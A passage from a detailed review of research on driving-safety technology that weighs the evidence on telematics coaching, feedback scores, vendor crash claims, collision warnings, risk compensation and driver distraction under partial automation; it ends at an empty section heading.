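Handheld phone use didn't improve. Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that the app's default settings were too generous. The average driver handled the phone for 6 percent of driving time and received the equivalent of an A. Jeffrey Ebert, the lead author, says that the grade should have been a C and that drivers probably ignored phone use and worked on behaviours with worse grades.

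This is the misperception from the economic model above, except that here the coach's grades encouraged it. A driver who holds a phone for about four minutes an hour and gets an "A" learns that this is fine. The generous grade may have done further harm in the group with assigned goals, because the algorithm chose goals from low-scoring behaviours and so was unlikely to choose phone use for most people.

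The explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. Drivers may instead find phone use harder to give up than speeding. But Penn Medicine notes that many of the same researchers had reduced phone use in earlier studies that targeted it directly, with weekly cash or a game with points and a leaderboard. Researchers could test the first explanation directly by grading the same drivers' phone use more harshly and leaving the payment unchanged.

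*The effect of telematic based feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviour* (2021) reports on an earlier, smaller trial that tried to separate the effect of feedback from that of money. It covered 174 drivers over 28 weeks, randomly assigned to three groups. One group received feedback in a weekly text message and could look up more detail. Another received the same feedback and lost money for risky driving beyond a set limit. The control group received neither. Neither treatment significantly improved the main outcomes, which were the chances of speeding, hard acceleration and hard braking on a trip.

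The group that could lose money did score 2.6 points higher than the control group on an overall scale of 0 to 100, and its results for the main outcomes consistently pointed towards safer driving. The trial averaged fewer than 60 drivers per group, so it could easily have missed improvements of the size that Ebert and colleagues found with more than six times as many per group. The trial gives some support to the idea that financial incentives matter, but it doesn't show that feedback alone is useless.

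The effect of financial rewards may also fade once they stop. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* summarises a Dutch-led field experiment in which rewards modestly reduced speeding among young drivers, but speeding increased again after the rewards ended. Ebert and colleagues saw a more lasting change, perhaps because their drivers had formed habits or cared about safety for its own sake. Six weeks is a short time to test this. Evidence from fleets that ended their coaching comes later, with the evidence on skills.

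### Why looking at a score might make driving worse

The main contrary result comes from *Does Immediate Feedback Make You Not Try as Hard?* (Choudhary, Shunko and Netessine, 2021), a study of drivers using a telematics app linked to insurance discounts. On average, drivers who had reviewed their detailed feedback then drove 14.9 percent worse than those who hadn't. The researchers estimate that this would shorten the time between accidents by 6.9 percent, or about a year.

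A simple comparison between drivers who look at their feedback and drivers who don't would be hard to trust. A driver who has just had a near miss might open the app to see whether it was recorded. Careless drivers might also check more often because their discount is at risk. In either case, bad driving would be correlated with looking at feedback even if the feedback had no effect.

Choudhary and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable. This is something that changes whether a person gets the treatment but has no other route to the outcome. Suppose, as an invented example, that an app sends a reminder to a random half of its users. Of those who get it, 50 percent open their feedback, compared with 20 percent of the rest. On the next trip, the group with reminders scores 3 points lower on average. The reminder changed the behaviour of only 30 percent of the group, so those people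 must account for the whole drop:

effect of looking = difference in scores ÷ difference in the share who looked = −3 ÷ 0.30 = −10 points

The calculation fails if the reminder affects driving in any other way. If the phone's buzz distracts drivers, for example, some of the 3 points is not due to feedback, and dividing by 0.30 more than triples the error. The estimate also applies only to people who looked because of the reminder, and could be quite wrong for those who check after every trip.

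The harm varied. Drivers whose performance had fallen sharply drove better after seeing the feedback, but falls that large made up only 3 percent of cases. Drivers just short of the score needed for an insurance discount also tried harder after seeing their feedback. This fits the idea that people try harder when effort might earn a reward and ease off when the reward seems safe. The researchers suggest that discounts should rise gradually with the score instead of jumping at a threshold.

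Masha Shunko, one of the researchers, offers a psychological explanation in the Foster School of Business' *When Feedback Backfires*. People tend to overrate their driving, so praise confirms their view and makes them complacent, while a score far below the target can make them give up. Shunko adds that the harmful effect doesn't last long. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, because an unusually good trip tends to be followed by a worse one. A fair test would compare drivers who saw a good score with drivers who had an equally good trip but didn't look at their score.

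This result can be consistent with that of Ebert and colleagues, whose drivers improved when they received feedback, because the two studies measured different effects. Ebert and colleagues tested the effect of assigning people to a 12-week programme of messages and money, whether or not they read the messages. Choudhary and colleagues estimated the effect of opening detailed feedback among people who already had the app. A programme could improve everyone's driving overall even if people drove a little worse just after seeing a good score.

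This doesn't remove the conflict completely. The Foster School's account gives an earlier estimate of 13 percent and describes comparing drivers who could review their last trip with drivers who had no access to such reports. That would be much closer to a test of whether providing any feedback helps. Ebert and colleagues also found that drivers who opened more of their weekly dashboards improved more. Keen drivers may both read their reports and try harder, so this isn't strong evidence that reading helped, but it points the opposite way.

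An experiment by the same research group, reported in *Nudging Drivers to Safety* (Choudhary, Shunko and colleagues, 2019), helps explain the difference. The researchers recruited drivers in India through an app that showed everyone a score after each trip, then randomly divided them into four groups. Every three days, three of the groups received a message comparing a recent score with the driver's personal best, personal average or previous trip, and urging them to keep improving. The fourth received a neutral message, such as a thank-you for joining. Nobody earned money for a better score.

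The main analysis covered the 529 of 1,069 drivers in the experiment who made trips both before and after the messages began. Average scores in the neutral group fell from 76.1 to 73.8. Scores rose by 2.7 points among drivers who saw their personal average and by 2.2 points among those who saw their personal best. They did not change significantly among drivers whose messages compared them with their previous trip. After adjustment for other differences, the personal-average and personal-best messages improved scores by about 0.18 standard deviations relative to the neutral group, a fairly small effect.

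Choudhary, Shunko and colleagues (2022), in the published version of *Nudging Drivers to Safety*, attribute the difference to how much each benchmark score varies. One trip may score 100 because the road was empty, and the next 60 because of a traffic jam, so a driver learns very little from beating the last score. A personal average changes slowly, which makes it a steadier target.

The experiment supports the view that a bare score after every trip does little good, since the neutral group received such scores and got worse. It can't show that the scores caused the decline, because every group received them, and people may have been losing interest in the app or facing heavier traffic. It does establish that drivers with the same app and scores can respond quite differently depending on the message that comes with them.

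### Alerts about the road ahead and messages written by AI

Some newer fleet systems warn drivers about hazardous locations instead of commenting on their driving. TREDS, a road safety centre at UC San Diego, tested in-cab alerts for truck drivers approaching active highway work zones. Across more than 228,000 vehicle visits to 4,080 work zones in California, drivers who received alerts slowed down significantly more than a control group that did not receive them.

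In a companion survey, 82 percent of drivers said they slowed down after an alert and 83 percent said they paid closer attention. The recorded speeds are better evidence than these answers, since drivers may tell a road safety centre what it wants to hear. If the alerts do any harm, it is probably at work zones missing from the system, where a driver used to alerts might assume that no alert means a clear road.

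In *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, Hazarika, Scott and colleagues (2026) report both benefits and drawbacks from interviews with 25 managers and later discussions with drivers. Video made coaching less argumentative because driver and manager could watch the event together instead of disputing what had happened. But drivers could become desensitized to constant alerts, and some avoided systems that they found intrusive or poorly suited to real roads. The researchers also warn that drivers may gradually come to rely on the technology instead of their own judgement.

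Interviews can identify these problems but can't show how common they are or how many crashes they cause. Managers also have an interest in concluding that good management makes the difference, but their view is consistent with the NIOSH study, in which coaching by supervisors seemed to work better than warning lights.

Generative AI might offer some of the benefits of a supervisor at a much lower cost. Kinnear's *From Pricing Risk to Preventing Harm* describes a six-month British trial with 5,000 private motor insurance customers. A generative system wrote short messages based on each person's recent driving, encouraging safer choices and praising good habits. The trial compared these customers with others who received standard telematics feedback, and measured personality traits and "driving mindfulness".

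Kinnear's conference summary gives no results, so it isn't yet evidence that AI coaching works. Even a positive result would show only that AI messages beat standard feedback, because the comparison has no group without feedback. A better-written message also may not replace the parents and supervisors in the other studies, who could not only explain the data but also take away the car keys or raise the matter again the next week.

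### Claims of 75 percent fewer crashes

Vendors of in-cab cameras and coaching systems have advertised crash reductions of 73 to 75 percent. None of the controlled results above comes close, even for hard braking or speeding, which should be easier to reduce than crashes. The advertised figures usually come from comparing a fleet's record before and after it bought the product. Teletrac Navman's *Impact Study* makes the same kind of comparison, but only to show how fast risky driving falls within 14 days of switching on real-time feedback.

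Companies often buy safety equipment after a bad year, which makes it hard to tell whether the equipment reduced crashes. A fleet that normally has four crashes a year might install cameras after a year with eight. If the cameras do nothing and crashes occur independently at the usual rate, the Poisson distribution gives the fleet a 24 percent chance of having two or fewer crashes the next year, a drop of at least 75 percent. A vendor with many small customers can choose fleets like this for its case studies.

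Chance matters less in a fleet with hundreds of crashes a year, but the fleet may no longer have the same drivers. Some leave because they dislike cameras, and managers may dismiss those with the worst clips. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* summarises a study by Soleymanian and colleagues of more than 100,000 customers of a US insurer, in which about 15 percent of those on a telematics policy dropped out in weeks 11 and 12. Hard braking then fell sharply among those still enrolled, probably because the worse drivers had left. A company may benefit from losing its most dangerous drivers, but the roads are no safer if those drivers go to work for a competitor.

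A fleet that adopts coaching may also drive fewer miles, buy trucks with automatic braking or retrain its staff in the same year, and any of these could reduce crashes. If a company counts only crashes that were its driver's fault, video that clears drivers of blame will also lower the total, even if the number of collisions stays the same.

The NIOSH study shows how much a comparison group can change the estimated effect of coaching. At the coached sites, the share of serious clips fell by 43 percent from the baseline to the coaching period. A vendor with data from only those sites could have credited the whole fall to coaching. But the share also fell by 22 percent at the comparison sites, and after allowing for this, the reduction is about 27 percent.

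Independent before-and-after studies have the same weakness. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (2016), the US truck safety regulator, sponsored a field test of in-cab lights and coaching. Truck Drivers US's *How effective are in cab monitoring and coaching systems* describes what appears to be the same project, with 354 drivers in seven fleets. Severe events fell by 64 percent in one fleet and 37 percent in another from a baseline month. These drops are large, but the report highlights only two of the seven fleets, and a month is a short baseline.

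Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020) describes a vendor that secretly fitted recorders to oil-field workers' pickups, so the baseline showed how they drove when they didn't know they were being monitored. After the company revealed the recorders and began coaching, speeding fell by 60 percent and aggressive driving by 50 percent. Drivers in the Pennsylvania trial already knew about the app during their baseline, which may be one reason their improvement was smaller. But coaching began when the oil-field workers learned about the recorders, so the results don't show how much the coaching added.

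Measured behaviour can also improve without a detectable change in safety. *Effects of a Non-video Onboard Monitoring System* followed 20 trucks in one fleet for about 1.2 million miles, covering the two months before the system was switched on and the four months after. The system gave drivers immediate feedback and sent summaries to managers. Speeding violations fell, but safety-critical events, such as near-crashes, did not. With only 20 trucks, the study could have missed a real reduction in these rarer events. Still, a company that looked only at speeding would have concluded that the system had made its drivers safer. The same problem arises with electronic logs of drivers' hours.

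NIOSH asks whether drivers who brake hard more often are also more likely to crash. The available estimates suggest that a change in recorded driving leads to a smaller change in crashes. Choudhary and colleagues equated 14.9 percent worse driving with a 6.9 percent shorter time between accidents. Ebert estimates that if every US driver joined a programme like the one in Pennsylvania, there would be 300,000 fewer crashes a year out of more than 6 million, or about 5 percent. Both figures are projections from driving data, not counts of crashes.

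The closest thing to a direct test is a study by Wouters and Bos, now more than twenty years old, which *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* also summarises. It compared company vehicles fitted with journey recorders to similar vehicles without them for 12 months. Accidents fell by 20 percent overall in the vehicles with recorders, though the change was statistically significant in only some of the fleets. An operator considering a coaching system has better reason to hope for a reduction of around 20 percent than one of 75 percent.

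## Do warnings and automatic braking lead to riskier driving?

Collision alarms and automatic brakes give drivers protection that a driving score does not, and drivers could respond by taking more risks. These systems leave the person driving and act only when something seems to be going wrong. Blind spot detection flashes a light when another vehicle approaches alongside from behind. Lane departure warning sounds or vibrates when the car drifts over a line without the indicator on, and forward collision warning does the same when the car is closing too fast on something ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes to avoid a collision.

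Two large studies seem to conflict. One recorded more speeding and hard braking in cars with the more urgent alarms, while the other found fewer crashes in cars with driver assistance.

### Opposite effects from two kinds of warning

*General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings* (Yang, Agarwal and Konana, 2025) used data that a large carmaker collected from sensors in its customers' cars. The sample covered 195,743 vehicles sold in 2018 and 2019, according to Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, an account from Agarwal's university. Some had only blind spot detection. Others had lane departure and forward collision warnings, which US buyers almost always got together. A control group had none of the three.

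According to New Atlas' *Your car's 'safety' bleeps may actually degrade safe driving*, the researchers counted a car as speeding if it went more than one standard deviation faster than the average on the same stretch of road, whatever the posted limit. They defined hard braking as slowing by more than 6 mph (about 10 km/h) per second, a lower threshold than the 16 km/h in the Ohio trial of teenagers.

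| Warning | Daily hard braking | Daily speeding | Speeding, for each extra month of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot detection | 6.76 percent less | 9.34 percent less | 0.40 percent less |
| Lane departure and forward collision | 5.65 percent more | 5.34 percent more | 0.32 percent more |

The first two columns compare each group with the control group. If the monthly change stayed the same for a year, speeding among drivers with the urgent alarms would rise by nearly 4 percent.

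The researchers adjusted for the cars' features and drivers' characteristics, but they did not assign the warnings at random. People who know they drive fast may be more eager to buy a collision alarm. That makes the monthly growth harder to explain, since a fast driver would presumably have driven fast from the first week. The growth could still reflect some other difference between the groups, for example if the alarms tend to come in more powerful cars and owners take a while to learn what the cars can do.

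Hard braking is also an ambiguous sign of riskier driving in a car with a collision alarm, because it may be the right response to the alarm. Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, found that when the vehicle ahead was slowing or stopped, drivers decelerated at an average of about 2 m/s² over the four seconds after an alarm. Their hardest braking could easily have passed the newer study's threshold of about 2.7 m/s². Speeding is better evidence of compensation, since neither alarm gives a driver a reason to go faster.

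### Why an urgent alarm might make driving worse

Yang, Agarwal and Konana explain the difference with the theory that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking (System 1) and a slow, deliberate one (System 2). A collision alarm requires an immediate reaction, so the driver brakes or steers by reflex and learns little about what led to the danger. Over time, drivers who hear frequent alarms may also come to believe that the car is keeping them safe. A blind spot light usually doesn't require an instant response, so the driver has time to think about the traffic alongside and adjust.

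The researchers tested this account by comparing men with women. They cited earlier work suggesting that women would be slower to take extra risks after urgent alarms and quicker to learn from informative ones, and New Atlas reports that the results showed this difference. This is rather weak support for the account, because men and women also differ in how, where and how much they drive, and any of these differences could change how they respond to a warning.

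The study also compares only two kinds of warning, which differ in more than urgency. A blind spot light comes on when another car is nearby, even if the driver has done nothing wrong, whereas the urgent alarms usually follow a lapse. The light is also less irritating. Either difference would fit the results as well as urgency does. Buyers also got the two urgent alarms together, so one of them could be responsible for the whole effect.

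A car's sensors also don't record what the driver believes. Risk compensation would produce more hard braking in the carmaker's data, but so would relying on the system to watch the road, since a driver who isn't watching the gap ahead brakes late. The increase in speeding fits risk compensation better, but inattentive drivers can also drift above the speed of surrounding traffic.

Other trials suggest that drivers can learn from urgent alarms. The trade magazine Work Truck describes one in which volunteers drove for four weeks with the alarms silenced but recorded, then for eight weeks with the alarms on. The rate of forward collision alerts fell by 45 percent among rural drivers and 30 percent among urban ones. Lane departure alerts fell by 54 percent among rural drivers and 70 percent among urban ones. However, the drivers also received a weekly safety score, which may have caused part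 of the drop. Fewer alerts also don't rule out faster driving on an open road, where nothing ahead would set off the alarm.

Flannagan and colleagues followed 1,958 General Motors cars for about a year and found no substantial evidence of harmful adaptation. The cars recorded when an alert would have sounded, even if the driver had switched the system off. Forward collision alerts became less common as owners drove more miles. Lane departure alerts became more common, including those set off by changing lanes without signalling, so drivers generally didn't learn from the alarm to use the indicator.

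The newer study's test could have missed the effect because every car had both systems, leaving no comparison group without them, and the researchers looked for adaptation in following distance and lane position instead of speed. Forward collision alerts were 19 percent more frequent with the system off than on, but this may not mean that the alarm made people more careful, because drivers chose when to switch it off, and those who set off the most alarms had the most reason to. For lane departure warnings, each additional alert on a trip was associated with 4 percent higher odds that the system was off.

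Many drivers switched that warning off. It was off for 71 percent of driving time in a car model that could only beep, and for 38 percent when drivers used a vibrating seat instead. Drivers who turn the warning off can't be relying on it to drive faster, but they also get no safety benefit from it.

### Fewer crashes in Texas

In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) counted crashes instead of inferring them from how people drove. They combined records of all vehicles registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 with police accident reports. Their definition of driver assistance covers automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning, blind spot systems and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead.

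The researchers compared trims, the versions of a model that a carmaker sells at different prices. A comparison of all cars with and without these systems would mislead, because newer and more expensive cars differ in many other ways, as do their owners. The Acura MDX, for example, got driver assistance in its top trim from the 2015 model year and in its middle trim from 2018, while the basic trim went without it throughout.

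Some invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose that there are equal numbers of cars in each group, and that the 2014 top trim has 50 accidents in a year and the 2015 top trim has 42. The basic trim goes from 60 to 58 over the same two model years. Some change common to both trims, such as better tyres, might explain that drop of about 3 percent. Without driver assistance, the 2015 top trim should then have had about 48 accidents:

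50 × (58 ÷ 60) = 48.3

It had 42, or 13 percent fewer. The study makes such comparisons across thousands of combinations of model, trim and year. Its statistical model allows each trim to have its own accident level in each calendar year, and similarly allows for differences between model years of each car.

Driver assistance reduced single-vehicle accidents by 14 percent, multi-vehicle accidents by 11 percent, and fatal single-vehicle accidents by 32 percent. Maheshri and colleagues suggest that a lane departure warning might wake a drowsy driver who would otherwise have hit a wall or gone off an embankment.

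For fatal accidents involving more than one vehicle, the estimated drop was only 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 22 percent fall to a 28 percent rise. That range is wide enough that the systems may have prevented many of these deaths, or drivers may have become more dangerous to other people. The researchers point out that a car with automatic braking can avoid hitting another vehicle but can do little to avoid being hit by one, especially when few other cars have the equipment. This could explain a small effect, though they say it isn't clear why the estimate is so imprecise. They don't report deaths among pedestrians and cyclists separately, so the study can't show whether risk shifted to them as Peltzman described.

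The result depends on the assumption that people who bought the top trim in the first year with driver assistance did not differ systematically from those who bought it in other years. The method does allow for differences between trims, since people who choose a top trim may well be safer drivers than people who choose a basic one. But if careful drivers moved up to the top trim because it now had automatic braking, the estimated benefit of the equipment would include the effect of their caution.

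The researchers checked this assumption against marketing data on more than 200,000 vehicle owners. Buyers were slightly more likely to be male, married and educated once driver assistance arrived, but most differences were under 5 percent. The largest, nearly 20 percent, was for Black buyers, and the researchers think it is unrelated to attitudes to safety. Early and late adopters also had similar crash rates before they got driver assistance. The assumption is therefore plausible, though demographic data can't show how much someone cares about safety.

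Top trims also had features such as better headlights and surround cameras, and if a carmaker added any of these in the same year as driver assistance, the study's estimate would include their benefit too. The published equation for the number of accidents also has no term for the number of cars in each group, so a fall in top-trim sales could look like an improvement in safety. The researchers found no increase in the top trims' share of sales, but they don't report whether it fell. They did rule out a drop in mileage of more than about 4 percent.

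### How both results can hold

The Texas estimates already include the effects of drivers' responses. If someone with automatic braking texts more at the wheel and crashes as a result, the crash is in the police records. Drivers in Texas may have compensated as much as those in the carmaker's data and still had fewer accidents, because the equipment prevented more accidents than their riskier driving caused.

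Yang, Agarwal and Konana estimate that the extra hard braking in cars with the urgent alarms reduced the benefit, measured in collisions prevented, by 1.71 percent, and that the extra speeding reduced it by 1.66 percent. New Atlas reports that these alarms still cut collisions by 15 percent overall.

Their wording leaves some doubt about the size of the offset. If 1.71 percent is a share of the benefit, the offset is only 0.017. If it means percentage points, the alarms would have cut collisions by 16.71 percent had driving stayed the same:

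offset = 1 − (15 ÷ 16.71) = 0.10

Adding the figure for speeding brings the offset to about 0.18, although this probably counts some of the same driving twice. On any of these estimates, drivers kept most of the benefit. For blind spot detection, the offset is negative because drivers drove more safely, which accounts for roughly 2 or 3 percentage points of the reported 19 percent cut in collisions.

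The decimal places in these figures overstate their precision. The calculation in effect treats a 1 percent change in hard braking or speeding as a change of about 0.3 percent in collisions, but the true relationship may be different for drivers who have alarms. It also leaves out riskier behaviour that produces neither hard braking nor speeding, such as looking at a phone in slow traffic.

The Texas study can't provide a better estimate of the offset because it measures only the actual reduction in single-vehicle accidents, which was 14 percent. If accidents would have fallen by 28 percent had everyone driven as before, the offset was 0.5. If they would have fallen by 14 percent, the offset was zero, and if by 10 percent, people became more careful.

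Insurers' figures come from real crashes, so they already include any change in how people drive with the equipment. A 2025 presentation published by the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, credits automatic emergency braking with a 50 percent crash reduction and lane departure warning with 11 percent, but each figure refers only to the kind of crash that the system is meant to prevent. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* reports that crash reductions compound as carmakers add more features. Its data are insurance claims on Mazda cars, which also reflect drivers' responses. To estimate how much riskier driving offsets the expected crash reduction, a researcher would need a separate prediction of how the equipment performs when people drive exactly as they did without it.

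Maheshri and colleagues found that the benefit varied little with a vehicle's size or price, and saw no sign in this that drivers had systematically changed their behaviour because of their attitudes to risk. This is weak evidence against riskier driving, because the benefit would still vary little if drivers of every kind of vehicle became slightly less careful.

The two studies also measure change over time differently. The Texas benefit was larger for cars built some years after a trim first got driver assistance, perhaps because the equipment had improved. Yang, Agarwal and Konana found that owners sped more the longer they had the urgent alarms. Later cars can be safer than earlier ones even if each owner grows a little less careful, and the Texas results don't show whether the benefit shrinks while one person owns the car.

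Neither study isolates how people respond to automatic braking. Based on Hedlund's conditions, it might lead to less compensation than an alarm, because a driver can own the car for years without feeling it brake by itself. But a driver who has read about the system in the brochure may trust it more than an alarm, which still depends on the driver's own reactions.

### Switching the systems on and off

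Drivers who buy these systems may differ from those who don't, and a trial that turns the systems on and off in the same cars avoids that problem. *Behavioural Response to Advanced Driver Assistance System (ADAS)* (Khattak, Brijs and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 18 drivers in Belgium and 14 in Vietnam. Everyone drove for three weeks without driver assistance, six weeks with it and three more without it, while the researchers recorded risky events per 100 km. The systems may have been similar to the combination of collision warning, headway warning and lane-keeping assistance in a related paper by an overlapping team, *A Comparative Study of Factors Influencing ADAS Acceptance in Belgium and Vietnam* (Brijs, Vu and colleagues, 2024).

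People generally drove more safely with the systems on, though the results varied by country and type of behaviour. Many returned to their old habits in the final weeks, when the systems were off but researchers were still recording. This makes it more likely that the systems caused the improvement, because an improvement caused only by being watched should have lasted. It also suggests that the warnings worked as reminders and taught people little that lasted.

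The trial had only 32 drivers, too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably or to show much about crashes. Six weeks may also be too short for overconfidence to develop, if it builds month by month as in the carmaker's data. But the trial is evidence against the idea that drivers start taking more risks as soon as they have a safety system.

### What drivers say they do

Interviews can reveal motives and habits that sensors miss. For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) analysed hour-long telephone interviews with sixty Australian drivers aged 19 to 78. Every driver had a car with at least three assistance features, although some had hardly used them.

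One woman said her husband normally drove at 120 km/h on rural roads with a limit of 100, because he knew the collision alarm would sound and the car would brake. This closely fits the definition of risk compensation, but it is her account of his reasoning. She also said he doesn't believe in speed limits, so he might drive just as fast in a car without an alarm.

Another driver described the opposite response, staying further behind the car in front to avoid setting off the collision warning. Some people turned off lane or speed warnings because they found them irritating. The same kind of warning can make one driver more careful and another less careful, so an average across thousands of cars may hide both effects.

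More interviewees described harmful changes than helpful ones, but harmful changes may not be more common on the road. The interviewers asked what other drivers did wrong with the systems, which invites stories of misuse. People may also misremember their habits or play down behaviour they are ashamed of, and only one researcher coded the transcripts. The interviews show that these responses occur, but not how often they occur or how many crashes they cause.

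They also raise a doubt about blind spot detection, which had the better results in the carmaker's data. Several drivers admitted they had stopped looking over their shoulder before changing lanes because they trusted the system to flag any car alongside. One said the habit persisted in a vehicle without the system, where the absence of a signal still seemed to mean the lane was clear. The carmaker's measures of speeding and hard braking would show only improvement in a driver who sped less and braked more gently but made this mistake at every lane change.

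## Do drivers stop watching the road under partial automation?

Watching the road is nearly all of the driver's job under partial automation, so a driver who stops watching neglects far more than one who relies on blind spot detection and skips a glance before changing lanes.

For most of a motorway trip, a driver supervising partial automation doesn't need to intervene. The car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and a driver who looks away for a few seconds usually finds that nothing has changed. But if the lane markings fade or another car cuts in, the driver may have only a second or two to notice that the system can't handle the situation and take over. At 100 km/h, a driver who spends five seconds reading a message travels about 140 metres in that time.

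The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, suggests that one reason attention slips is "underload", in which people who have little to do put less effort into monitoring. In a simulator experiment the review describes, Greenlee and colleagues asked drivers to tell hazardously stopped vehicles from safely stopped ones. Drivers got worse at this during the trip, and the decline was steeper with partial automation than in manual driving. Spotting hazards was their assigned task, so they hadn't simply decided to do something else.

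The review also describes a Swedish motorway study in which partial automation made drivers sleepier mainly at night, when they were already tired. This matters more to haulage companies whose drivers work at night than to daytime commuters.

### A month with Pilot Assist

Outside the laboratory, drivers can also use the spare time to eat or look at a phone. Researchers at MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, studied this with Volvo's Pilot Assist. The system combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car centred in its lane, and Volvo expects drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers lent Volvo S90s to people around Boston for four weeks, filmed them, and told them to drive as they would in their own car.

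IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported that ten Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Signs included using a phone, adjusting the car's controls and taking both hands off the wheel. IIHS later found errors in its video coding and raised the figure to more than three times.

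The correction adds that drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the beginning, but this seems to mix up two comparisons. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed the same ten drivers again and added 19 more. For the original ten, the odds of driving hands-free in the last two weeks were about 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, and about 10 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. Even then, they had both hands off the wheel for only 6 percent of the time the system was on.

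The table gives the share of time on motorways and similar roads that each group spent on "visual-manual" activities, such as handling a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming. Group A is the original ten, so its results don't independently confirm the earlier study.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
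| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 percent | 5.7 percent | 16.8 percent | 18.8 percent |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 percent | 7.4 percent | 9.6 percent | 24.7 percent |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 percent | 31.8 percent | 18.7 percent | 33.7 percent |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when they drove manually. By the last two weeks, their distraction with the system on had more than tripled and was higher than in manual driving. This looks like automation complacency that develops as people see the system work. From the start, group C was distracted for about a third of the time with Pilot Assist on.

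### How far to trust the Pilot Assist results

These percentages come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in total during the last two weeks, so its 24.7 percent is roughly nine minutes of distraction. Nearly all of that was eating, grooming and similar tasks, and one driver eating breakfast on the way to work could account for much of it. In group A, the threefold rise was not quite statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.96 to 11.2).

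Group C supplied about 26 of the 31.5 hours of driving with Pilot Assist, but its cars ran different software from the other groups' cars. Volvo dealers had updated the software during routine servicing. The first update, which groups B and C both had, kept the automatic steering on in places where it used to switch off, such as tunnels and exits without lane lines. The second, which only group C had, made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent.

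The researchers also recruited and trained group C differently. Groups A and B commuted five days a week, with at least half an hour of highway driving each way. Group C commuted three or four times a week and drove at least 100 miles (160 km) on highways. Training for A and B emphasised the system's limits, whereas group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, suggests that drivers may become distracted sooner if they often drive on roads where the system performs well. The training could explain the result equally well, and nobody can separate the two explanations with only nine drivers. If the training is responsible, a fleet manager who introduces partial automation by praising it may be encouraging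 complacency.

Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. If they tended to do so on quiet stretches, when they might have eaten a snack anyway, automation would not explain all of the difference from manual driving. Drivers in groups A and C also became more distracted when driving manually, perhaps because they grew more relaxed in a borrowed car full of cameras.

The measure mostly captures what drivers did with their hands, so it can overstate how long they looked away from the road. Drivers in group C held a phone for 9 percent of their total driving time but typed on it or otherwise manipulated it for only 0.5 percent.

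Still, other evidence supports this. In a 20-month study summarised by the Department for Transport, Dunn and colleagues found that experienced users were nearly twice as likely to do something else while driving with partial automation as while driving manually. New users did other things less often with the automation on than with it off, as groups A and B did at first. Reagan and colleagues also found smaller and less consistent changes when drivers used adaptive cruise control without automated steering, so handing over the steering may be what frees people to do other things.

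### Do drivers choose to go faster?

Drivers also speed more with these systems on. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) describes a study of 40 people around Boston who borrowed either a Volvo S90 or a Range Rover Evoque. The Evoque had adaptive cruise control but no lane centring. On motorways and similar roads, drivers were 24 percent more likely to exceed the limit with the systems on. The published version, *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022), reports speeding rates in free-flowing traffic of 95 percent with adaptive cruise control, 96 percent with lane centring added, and 77 percent in manual driving.

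The systems made the largest difference to how far drivers exceeded the limit in 55 mph (89 km/h) zones, where speeders averaged about 8 mph over without them and a little more than 1 mph faster with them. Using a standard formula rather than crash counts, IIHS estimates that the extra speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10 percent. The estimate leaves out the longer following distance that adaptive cruise control usually keeps.

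*The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior* (Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman, 2025) found the same pattern in other cars. The study followed 24 drivers for a month each, over about 38,000 miles (61,000 km) in total. Some drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot and others a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise. In both cars, drivers sped for significantly longer and by a slightly larger margin with partial automation on.

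The increase in time spent speeding could be risk compensation, in which drivers go faster because they trust the car to brake. But much of it could occur without anyone accepting more risk. Suppose a driver likes to travel at about 68 mph where the limit is 65. When the driver works the pedal, the car's speed varies evenly between 62 and 74 mph, so it is over the limit 75 percent of the time. With cruise control set to 68, the car is over the limit all the time, at the same average speed.

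But steadier driving can't explain why people exceeded the limit by more. In the example, the driver averages 4.5 mph over the limit while speeding manually and 3 mph over with cruise control. IIHS points to the buttons that change the set speed in steps of 5 mph. Someone who would otherwise drive at 63 might settle for 65. Drivers may also leave the setting alone when the limit drops from 65 to 55, which would fit the larger effect in the slower zones.

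Adding lane centring to cruise control barely changed how often people sped. If they were speeding because they felt protected, a car that also steers might make them speed more, so this slightly favours the idea that they set a speed and leave it. But 77 percent were already speeding in manual driving and 95 percent with cruise control, which left little room for a further rise. A better test would compare the speed drivers select with their own manual speed on the same road, then check whether they lower the setting when the limit falls.

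Cruise control that follows the posted limit would help drivers who speed because they forget to adjust it. But drivers who want to go faster might switch it off, and then they would also lose the longer following distance it keeps.

### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

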